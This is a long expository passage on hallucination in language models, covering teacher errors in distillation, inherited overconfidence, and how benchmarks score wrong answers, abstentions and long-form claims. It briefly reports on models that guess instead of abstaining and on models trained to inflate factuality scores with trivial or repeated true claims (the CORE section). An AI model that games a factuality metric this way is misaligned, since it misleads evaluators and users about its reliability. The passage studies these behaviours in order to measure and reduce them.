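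The 42 examples with missing information or an unavailable source may matter more for hallucination than the 14 plain errors. One Alpaca instruction is to summarize a *New York Times* article, but it includes only a link. The teacher could not open the link but wrote a summary anyway. Another instruction in the audit is to identify the species of a bird in a picture that isn't there, and the answer names a western great egret. A student trained on such answers learns to describe things it has not seen. For tasks with missing numbers, the researchers likewise think a model should ask the user for the numbers instead of making them up.

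The audit can't show how common errors are in Alpaca's data as a whole, because the volunteers had chosen these examples for correction. Volunteers can also spot a wrong sum more easily than a wrong date in an obscure person's life, so some kinds of factual error are probably underrepresented.

*Donkii* reports that errors in instruction data sometimes pass directly into the tuned models, but its experiments on this are preliminary. A single false answer among 52,000 may do little, because a model learns little from any one answer. An error that the teacher repeats across many answers is more dangerous, and may also be harder to catch with the method that worked best in the audit, which looks for answers that stay improbable to a model during training. This method ranked factual errors well above chance, with an average precision of 56% against 30% for a random order, but there were only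 14 such errors in the test.

Developers can avoid training on the teacher's text by having the student write the answers and scoring them with the teacher's probabilities, a method called on-policy distillation. The teacher's mistakes can still reach the student through the scores. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) found this with Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They had each student answer the same prompt 16 times and checked whether the training loss favoured an answer that ended correctly or one that ended wrongly. Depending on the task, it favoured the wrong one on 22–39% of prompts with Gemma teachers and 32–66% with Qwen teachers.

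The worst results came from SuperGPQA, a hard test of knowledge, where the share rose from 60% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A larger teacher therefore does not guarantee better guidance. However, the loss adds up differences over the whole text, including the reasoning, so it may favour an answer for being shorter or closer to the teacher's style, even when the teacher does not have the fact wrong.

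### Students that avoid a teacher's errors

A student can make fewer mistakes than its teacher on questions the teacher usually gets right, and more on questions the teacher usually gets wrong. Suppose a teacher is asked for the capital of Tanzania in a hundred different wordings, and answers Dodoma, which is correct, 70 times and Dar es Salaam 30 times. A student that learns these proportions and always gives its most probable answer will say Dodoma every time. If the teacher instead answers Dar es Salaam 70 times, the student will be wrong every time.

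*The Oracle and The Prism* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a student model filtered out its teacher's hallucinations. The task was to explain why a system had recommended a film or a local business to someone. The teacher, FLAN-T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters, and the student, based on BART, has 140 million. Thirty graduate students rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, meaning how well they were grounded in the person's viewing or visiting history. The student model scored 4.12 for films and 4.06 for businesses, compared with the teacher's 2.92 and 2.87.

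The teacher once wrote that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz*. In such cases, the student often gave safer explanations. Zhang suggests that the student is too small to reproduce everything in the training data, so it learns the common patterns and treats the wildest errors as outliers. This explanation resembles the outvoting in the Tanzania example, but the study did not test it.

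This result may not carry over to a general assistant. The untrained student scored 3.20 for films, more than the teacher, so the teacher was easy to beat. The student could also do well by saying less, since "you'll like this movie because it's a comedy" leaves little room for error. When it got an unsuitable recommendation, it did hallucinate, describing *Seven Samurai* as a comedy about sex and relationships. The experiment also didn't test whether a small model can correct its teacher about a fact that neither knows well.

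### Confidence that belongs to the teacher

A model can express confidence through its wording, a stated percentage or the probabilities it gives to tokens. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A student can copy a well-calibrated teacher and still be overconfident. For example, a calibrated teacher that gives 90% confidence on a set of questions gets 90% of them right. A student that gives the same confidence but gets only 60% right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

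*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. A reliability measure fitted to the teacher overestimates the student's reliability in situations that only the teacher can handle. The survey found few studies of whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents, and describes the question as largely untested.

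*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees extra information, such as a correct solution, while the student sees only the question. Both also state how confident they are in each answer. A teacher that can see the solution has good reason to state confidence near 100%, and the student learns to do the same.

In the researchers' notation, the student answers question *x* correctly with probability μ(*x*), and the teacher, given extra information *z*, does so with probability μ_T(*x*, *z*). A calibrated student would state μ(*x*) as its confidence. But the student effectively learns to state the average of μ_T(*x*, *z*) over the information the teacher gets, which is higher than μ(*x*) whenever that information helps. If the student is right 40% of the time and the teacher 95%, the student learns to state about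 95% confidence.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions, with two methods of self-distillation called SDFT and SDPO:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 points |
| After SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 points |
| After SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 points |

In the researchers' results, distillation raised the students' stated confidence in all eight combinations of model, task and method, including on questions they still got wrong. Accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight, which contradicts the researchers' claim that distillation widens it. With SDFT on a tool-use task, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 99.6% and was almost never higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

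Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that the confidence comes from the training target by changing only the confidence stated there. They had the student answer each question several times and replaced the stated confidence with the share of correct answers. After SDFT with this change, accuracy on the science questions was 50.0%, about the same as before, but average confidence fell from 97.2% to 38.2%, leaving the student somewhat underconfident.

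In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They had Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, answer TriviaQA questions, then trained the base model of the same family on the answers. Each answer included Qwen3-14B's reasoning and a confidence score. When they left the scores unchanged, the student became nearly as miscalibrated as its teacher.

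They then replaced each score with an estimate from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity just before it answers. For instance, the model had been 85% confident that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, but the right answer is Glasgow. They changed 85 to 66 and left the false answer in place. They also kept only examples whose wording fitted the new score. On datasets other than TriviaQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 54 percentage points in the original model and 11 in the student trained on the corrected scores.

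The training data still gave York as the answer, so a student can learn to make a false statement with less confidence. Correcting the confidence doesn't supply the missing fact, but it does give the user a warning that Alpaca's style of training would have removed.

### Training on text or on probabilities

Alpaca learned from one written answer per instruction, which contains less information than the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is asked for the capital of Tanzania and gives Dodoma a probability of 0.7 and Dar es Salaam 0.3, a single sampled answer shows only one of them. Training on the probabilities moves the student towards 0.7 and 0.3, and so does training on sampled answers if there are enough of them. With only one sample, a student that memorises the answer moves towards a probability of 1 for whichever city was sampled. Developers who train on the probabilities match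 them one token at a time, because there are too many possible answers to list.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found some evidence of this narrowing. They trained students from DistilGPT2, a very small model, on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave answers that varied less than the teacher's. Training on five answers per question raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353. But in a second experiment, where all the students learned from the same fixed answers, their answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. The models are also far weaker than any current assistant, so these results support little more than sampling several answers per question when that takes little extra compute.

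A teacher's probabilities may also poorly reflect what it has stored. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher on multiple-choice maths questions. The teacher answered 45% of them correctly, while a probe that read its internal activity picked the right option 52% of the time. Small students that learned from the probe's probabilities did better than those that learned from the teacher's, on these questions and on three other sets. The probe was trained on the correct answers, so it could also correct some of the teacher's mistakes. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

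Some of what the student learns from the teacher's probabilities is also irrelevant. Zhan and colleagues found that much of the measured difference between teacher and student came from common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, in places where neither model was likely to use them. Each of these differences is tiny, but together they can outweigh the differences on the few tokens that carry the answer.

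A developer can use the teacher's probabilities to decide when to trust it. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, found that distillation gave a 3-billion-parameter student a median improvement of 4% where its teacher was confident, but only 0.5% where the teacher was uncertain. They therefore made the loss depend on the teacher's confidence. When the teacher is confident, the student learns to cover all the options to which the teacher gives a high probability. When the teacher is less confident than the student, the student learns to concentrate on the teacher's main options. A separate rule skips training examples on which the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not.

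A GPT-2 student trained with the adjusted loss scored 21.0 out of 100 for factuality, as judged by another language model, compared with 16.7 with the standard loss. A small Gemma 2 model improved similarly, from 18.2 to 21.6. On a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model, a simpler existing method did better than the adjusted loss. The scores are all low, so avoiding a teacher's unreliable signals made these students somewhat more accurate but not reliable. The method also can't detect errors that the teacher makes confidently.

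### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation gives a model the teacher's style but little of its knowledge, and that developers would gain more from a better base model. They used at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, by their estimate roughly a thousandth of the amount used to pretrain a base model. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more diverse dataset, closer to the scale of pretraining. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of adding a teacher's text to pretraining itself.

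The verdict also never applied to narrow tasks, where imitation worked well in 2023 and still does. Training on science questions, with a teacher that had extra information, raised Qwen3-8B's score on that kind of question from 31% to 81%. This large gain on one task doesn't show that the model learned many new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the closest recent repeat of the broad imitation experiment, using Alpaca's data to train a small Qwen model. By the end of standard fine-tuning, a judge liked the model's answers more, but they were no more accurate. That agrees with the 2023 result on style, but the test included only facts the model already knew, so it couldn't have detected new knowledge.

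Recent small models still lack many facts and are overconfident about them. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 27% on EntityQuestions and 7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model from Mistral, scored 66%, 21% and 6%. On SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points.

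*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families. The tuned versions were 8 to 11 points less accurate. They also made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. In Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

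Part of this increase came from the chat format, but when the researchers gave three of the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common. When they asked the tuned models each question ten more times, 68% of the confident errors kept recurring with the same false name. A student that has only learned to imitate an average of possible answers should vary more than that, so asking again would reveal its uncertainty, but this often doesn't work after the full course of modern tuning.

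These results can't be attributed to imitation data alone, because the tuned models had gone through several stages of training. In one model family with a public version from each stage, Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers and that later training on preferences made the model favor wrong ones more strongly. The newer evidence is therefore consistent with the 2023 conclusion about factual knowledge but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would train two copies of a recent base model on the same questions, one with a stronger model's answers and the other with answers limited to what the base model knows.

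## Scoring short factual answers: wrong answers, abstentions and faulty answer keys

Researchers need a score that separates false answers from admissions of ignorance if they are to compare a student model trained on a stronger model's answers with one trained to stay within its own knowledge. The simplest tests use closed-book questions with one accepted answer each, and a grader compares the model's reply with an answer key. In older tests the grader was often a program that looked for an exact match, while in newer ones it is usually a second language model, which can recognise the right answer in different words.

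If the grader only separates right answers from all others, a false answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Many newer tests therefore count abstentions separately. But different ways of calculating a "hallucination rate" from these counts can give very different figures for the same model.

### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

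| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 60% | 15% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 23% |

Any of the last three rows could be called a hallucination rate. The second row is the number of false answers a user will see per 100 questions, and the third is the risk that a given answer is false. The fourth measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other would score 100% on that measure, despite making only one false statement.

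Model A has the higher accuracy, but the ranking can change if wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Model A scores 40 − 60*k* and Model B scores 35 − 15*k*. Model B therefore scores higher whenever the penalty is more than one ninth of a point. For most uses of a factual assistant, a false answer surely does enough harm to justify a larger penalty than that.

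### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests set this penalty at zero, and that this helps explain why models still guess after all the training that follows pretraining. Their statistical limit on falsehoods concerns the base model, before that training. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such tests, because it earns nothing, while an answer with any chance of being right earns more than nothing on average. For example, someone who guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right, while someone who abstains every time will score zero.

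"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers on a scale, but the rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose setting the penalty for a wrong answer from a confidence threshold, using the rule given earlier, and stating both in the question. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the instructions would state that a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people work similarly, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

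If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best when the penalty is high. Stating the penalty in the instructions lets a single model adjust and do best at every threshold. Researchers can also repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more often as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want such instructions in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. They think a few separate hallucination tests would change little while all the others still rewarded guessing.

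They acknowledge that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm of an error depends on the user and the task. Sorting answers into three categories is also crude. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a century, and a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question.

Like a penalty in training, a confidence threshold helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was so overconfident that it would probably still give many of its wrong answers if told to answer only when more than 75% confident.

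The paper also reports no experiment showing that developers train models to guess because of leaderboards, or that they would stop if the scoring changed. Kang and colleagues found that models follow the penalty in their own training reward, which supports part of the argument. But leaderboards can't explain why Alpaca guessed, since its developers trained it to copy text-davinci-003's answers. For a model like that, right-or-wrong grading matters mainly because it hides the guessing, since a student model that has learned to guess will score at least as well as an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

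### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Its developers made the questions hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. They chose short answers because a long one can contain dozens of claims. They left open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

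A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. For *R* right answers and *M* attempts on *N* questions, it works out as

F1 = 2*R*/(*N* + *M*).

Model A from the example scores 40% and Model B 46.7%, so F1 ranks the more cautious model first. But it discourages guessing only mildly, and least of all in models that know little. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 80% gains only from guesses with a better than 40% chance of being right, while a small model with an F1 of 10% gains from any guess with a chance above 5%.

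Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set down to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped questions whose sources conflicted. Two of the OpenAI models they tested resemble the invented pair:

| Result on SimpleQA Verified | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini |
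|---|---|---|
| Right | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| Wrong | 73.5% | 23.1% |
| Not attempted | 3.5% | 59.6% |
| F1 | 23.4% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini have nearly equal F1 scores, although o4-mini gave three times as many wrong answers. With an explicit penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 Mini overtakes o4-mini when the penalty reaches 0.11 points per wrong answer, again about one ninth.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o's F1 is 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and this selection probably caused at least part of that drop.

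### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes off a full point for every wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an automated agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). If the key gives the heating value of a fuel as 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The firm then calculates

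net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

and

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score is −20 for Model A and +20 for Model B. Their hallucination rates, shown in the last row of the invented example, are 100% and 23% respectively. Artificial Analysis describes this rate on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing.

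That rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it differs from the share of its answers that are false. Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5, which got 39% of the questions right. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues thought such cases were rare, since their most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

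### Small and leading models in late 2026

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, has since come close to abstaining on everything. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its 1 billion parameters. In May 2026, *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that it had a net score of −1, while other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar but weaker pattern for its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, which attempted only 29% of the questions.

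The next table compares them with a larger but still small model and a leading commercial one on the original version of the test. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and the hallucination rates for Qwen3.5 9B and Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% at most | about 1% | −1 | 1% |
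| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, although it answered almost none of the questions correctly. The rate is also misleading because it can hide large differences in the number of errors. Qwen3.5 9B and Claude Fable 5.1 have fairly similar rates, because both usually guess when they lack the right answer, but Qwen3.5 9B made nearly three times as many false statements. The results are encouraging for small models in one respect, because they show that a model with little knowledge doesn't have to guess. The two MiniCPM models answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen3.5 9B, yet made far fewer errors.

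In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It replaced questions that had become too easy with new ones, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

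The firm also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate 5%. This is close to the penalty for guessing that Kalai and colleagues asked for in mainstream rankings. But a model that answered nothing would earn 5 of the 15 available points, more than the 4 that Model A would earn for its 40 right answers.

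### The effect of the prompt

AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Even so, 35 of the 36 models in the original study attempted at least 65% of the questions, but none got more than 39% right. DeepSeek-V3 also answered when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

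These results suggest that asking a model to abstain often doesn't overcome its tendency to answer. They don't measure how much the request helps, which would require asking the same questions with and without it.

Other features of the prompt can also change the score. Gekhman and colleagues found that some answers changed when they used different solved examples before a question. Huang and colleagues found more confident errors in instruction-tuned models, and the chat format accounted for part of the increase. Researchers measuring how fine-tuning affects a model's factual accuracy therefore have to use the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, or at least test both kinds of prompt.

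### Errors in the answer key

A faulty answer key can cause a true answer to be scored as a hallucination. Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of SimpleQA's questions against the original references and new searches. They removed 101 because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources gave more than one answer, and another 44 because the sources disagreed too much about a number. In total, they removed 12%.

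The error rate for SimpleQA as a whole is probably lower. In earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key looks hard because models that answer it correctly get no credit. However, the 12% doesn't include faulty answers that they corrected.

Cleaning the key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0% to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues removed the disputed questions and set acceptable ranges for numbers, and the ranges alone added 1.9 points. Before that change, the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key listed 2,111,578.

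Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models. If a small model is wrong on 69% of questions, a few faulty answers in the key hardly affect the result. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on about 5%, so even a 2% error rate in the key could account for a good part of its recorded hallucinations. Artificial Analysis says it updated ambiguous and faulty questions for version 1.1, but does not say how many.

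### When the right answer changes

An answer key can also go out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), a review and test of hallucination, lists SimpleQA's rules, including one that accepted answers should not change over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits its closed-book questions to static facts and facts with a date in the question. Its example of a static fact is the capital of France, but capitals sometimes move, and Tanzania's moved so gradually that the change has no single date.

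Tanzania's ruling party decided in 1973 to move the capital from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma. The National Assembly moved in 1996, but most of the government stayed behind. In 2016 President John Magufuli announced that the rest would follow, and ministries and senior officials moved over the next few years. In 2018 Parliament passed an Act declaring Dodoma the capital.

This history explains why sources disagree. Taori and colleagues gave 1974, which is close to the decision but long before most of the move. Wikipedia's date, 1996, is the year the National Assembly moved. Alpaca's answer in March 2023 was wrong by any of these dates, though it was only about five years out of date if one counts from the 2018 Act.

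For a question without a date, a grader today should accept only Dodoma. The rules that Haas and colleagues wrote for their grading model settle most of the less direct replies:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Dodoma, although Dar es Salaam is the largest city" | Correct, because the extra detail doesn't contradict the key |
| "Dar es Salaam, but I'm not certain" | Incorrect, because it commits to the wrong city |
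| "Either Dodoma or Dar es Salaam" | Not attempted, because it commits to neither |

Adding a year to a question about Tanzania's capital makes the answer clear only for some years. The answer is Dar es Salaam for 1970 and Dodoma for 2020. In 1985, the ruling party had chosen Dodoma, but parliament and most of the government were still in Dar es Salaam, so a test with one accepted answer should leave out the question for that year.

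## Checking long answers: splitting claims, finding evidence and trusting the judge

A model's reply to a request for a biography may contain forty statements, some true and some false, and it has no answer key, unlike a question with one right answer, such as the capital of Tanzania. Grading the whole reply as right or wrong would give a biography with one wrong date the same grade as one that is entirely invented. Researchers therefore split the reply into claims, search for evidence on each claim, judge the claim against that evidence and combine the verdicts into a score.

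Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used version of this procedure. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each biography into claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The score of an answer is

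supported claims ÷ all claims,

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three models also made more errors later in their answers, which a test with one-line answers can't reveal.

In 2024, Wei and other researchers moved beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, an automatic checker. According to *HalluLens*, SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google Search for evidence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a similar checker that extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute, ignoring opinions, advice and fiction.

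### Splitting an answer into claims

Whole sentences are too large a unit to check. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. Language models can split such sentences into separate claims quite faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer. Another 13, or 3.2%, made no sense without the surrounding text. Song and colleagues give an example of this problem from FActScore's method, "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the actor.

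A method that splits answers into claims faithfully may still split the same answer differently on a second run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. This can change the score, because a false sentence lowers it more when split into three claims than when kept whole.

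Some extracted claims aren't worth checking. SAFE's output included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". When three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims but, Song and colleagues report, also discards claims that should be checked.

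Other claims depend on an earlier error. If a biography gives a footballer the wrong club and then describes the club's stadium, the description may be true but doesn't belong in the biography. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such claims as irrelevant, along with claims that were off the subject. Irrelevant claims made up 8–15% of the material and counted against the score. Leaving them out raises InstructGPT's score from about 42% to 49%, ChatGPT's from 58% to 65% and PerplexityAI's from 71% to 85%. The ranking stays the same, but PerplexityAI gains the most.

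Splitting a sentence can also remove the connection it asserts between facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing whether the victory strengthened the reputation. *TriQua* (2026) tries to preserve more context by attaching qualifiers to a basic statement. For example, the year 1996 could be a qualifier on the statement that Tanzania's National Assembly moved to Dodoma, instead of the two being split into separate claims.

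### Two people with one name

A paragraph can be false even though every claim in it is true of somebody. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies from Wikipedia passages about people who share a name. A Llama 2 model wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such person existed. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. The paragraph still gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports both claims.

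Chiang and Lee's alternative score puts claims in one group if a reader would take them to be about the same person. It then checks the whole group against a single Wikipedia page. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Each claim checked separately | Each apparent person checked against one page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
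| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The two smaller models swap ranks. Llama copied more from the passages, which helped it when annotators checked each claim separately, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. Chiang and Lee chose only ambiguous names, so scores would drop less on an ordinary set of biographies.

### Finding evidence

When a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, the claim may be false or just hard to look up. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because no result covered some part of the claim. For example, one claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers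 and the Meiji era.

VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported", so subtracting its score from one does not give a hallucination rate. A model that writes about well-documented subjects will score better than one that makes equally accurate claims about obscure subjects.

The choice of evidence source can affect the score more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of supported claims fell from 35% with web results to 14% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Two of the tuned models they compared scored slightly below this Llama model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia.

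*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE. The correlation between the two sources was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. But correlation doesn't measure an overall drop. If Wikipedia supported exactly half as many claims in every answer, the correlation would still be 1. The prompts were also different, since LongFact covers 38 broad topics and many of the biographies are of little-known people.

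Searching for every claim is also slow and expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with commercial models, then trained smaller open models to do the work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) develops a faster version of their method. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a recent system called FaStFact skips the search when a model is confident about a claim. FaStFact also collects longer passages, because short search snippets often leave out the relevant part. Skipping searches saves money but relies on the checking model's own memory, which may contain the same error as the answer.

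### Judging each claim

Min and colleagues measured how much a judge needs evidence. They had ChatGPT label claims true or false, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia:

| Author of the biographies | Supported, according to people | According to ChatGPT from memory | According to ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
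| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it accepted so many of InstructGPT's and its own that PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three, came last. Giving it the passages restored the correct order, though the scores were still somewhat too high. Another judge, which combined a small LLaMA model with a second method, came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but was 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. These scores are averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out, so a judge can get a model's score nearly right and still often be wrong about which sentences are false.

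The original version is also hard to reproduce because it split the answers with a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the procedure.

VeriScore tends to be too strict. Two members of Amatya's team independently judged 300 claims using the evidence that VeriScore had retrieved. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. At those rates, if VeriScore accepted 40 of 100 claims, the evidence would actually support about 60, made up of 39 it accepted and 21 it rejected. This correction is uncertain because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates leave out claims on which the two people disagreed.

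### Trivial truths

The last step, combining the verdicts, is the easiest to exploit. Suppose an answer about a person makes five claims and three are true, so it scores 60%. If the model adds that the person was born, had parents, lived on Earth, ate food and slept at night, eight of ten claims are true and the score rises to 80%, even though the answer still contains both false claims.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive biographies could score over 80% while saying almost nothing. Their remedy filters the claims before anyone checks them. It drops a claim that follows from another claim in the answer, so ten paraphrases count once. It also gives each remaining claim *c* a weight of about

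−log P(*c* | *H*),

where *H* is a list of things that are true of nearly everyone in the test, such as "this is a person". A claim with a probability of 0.99 given that list has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 6.9. The filter keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight and can discard those that the list already implies.

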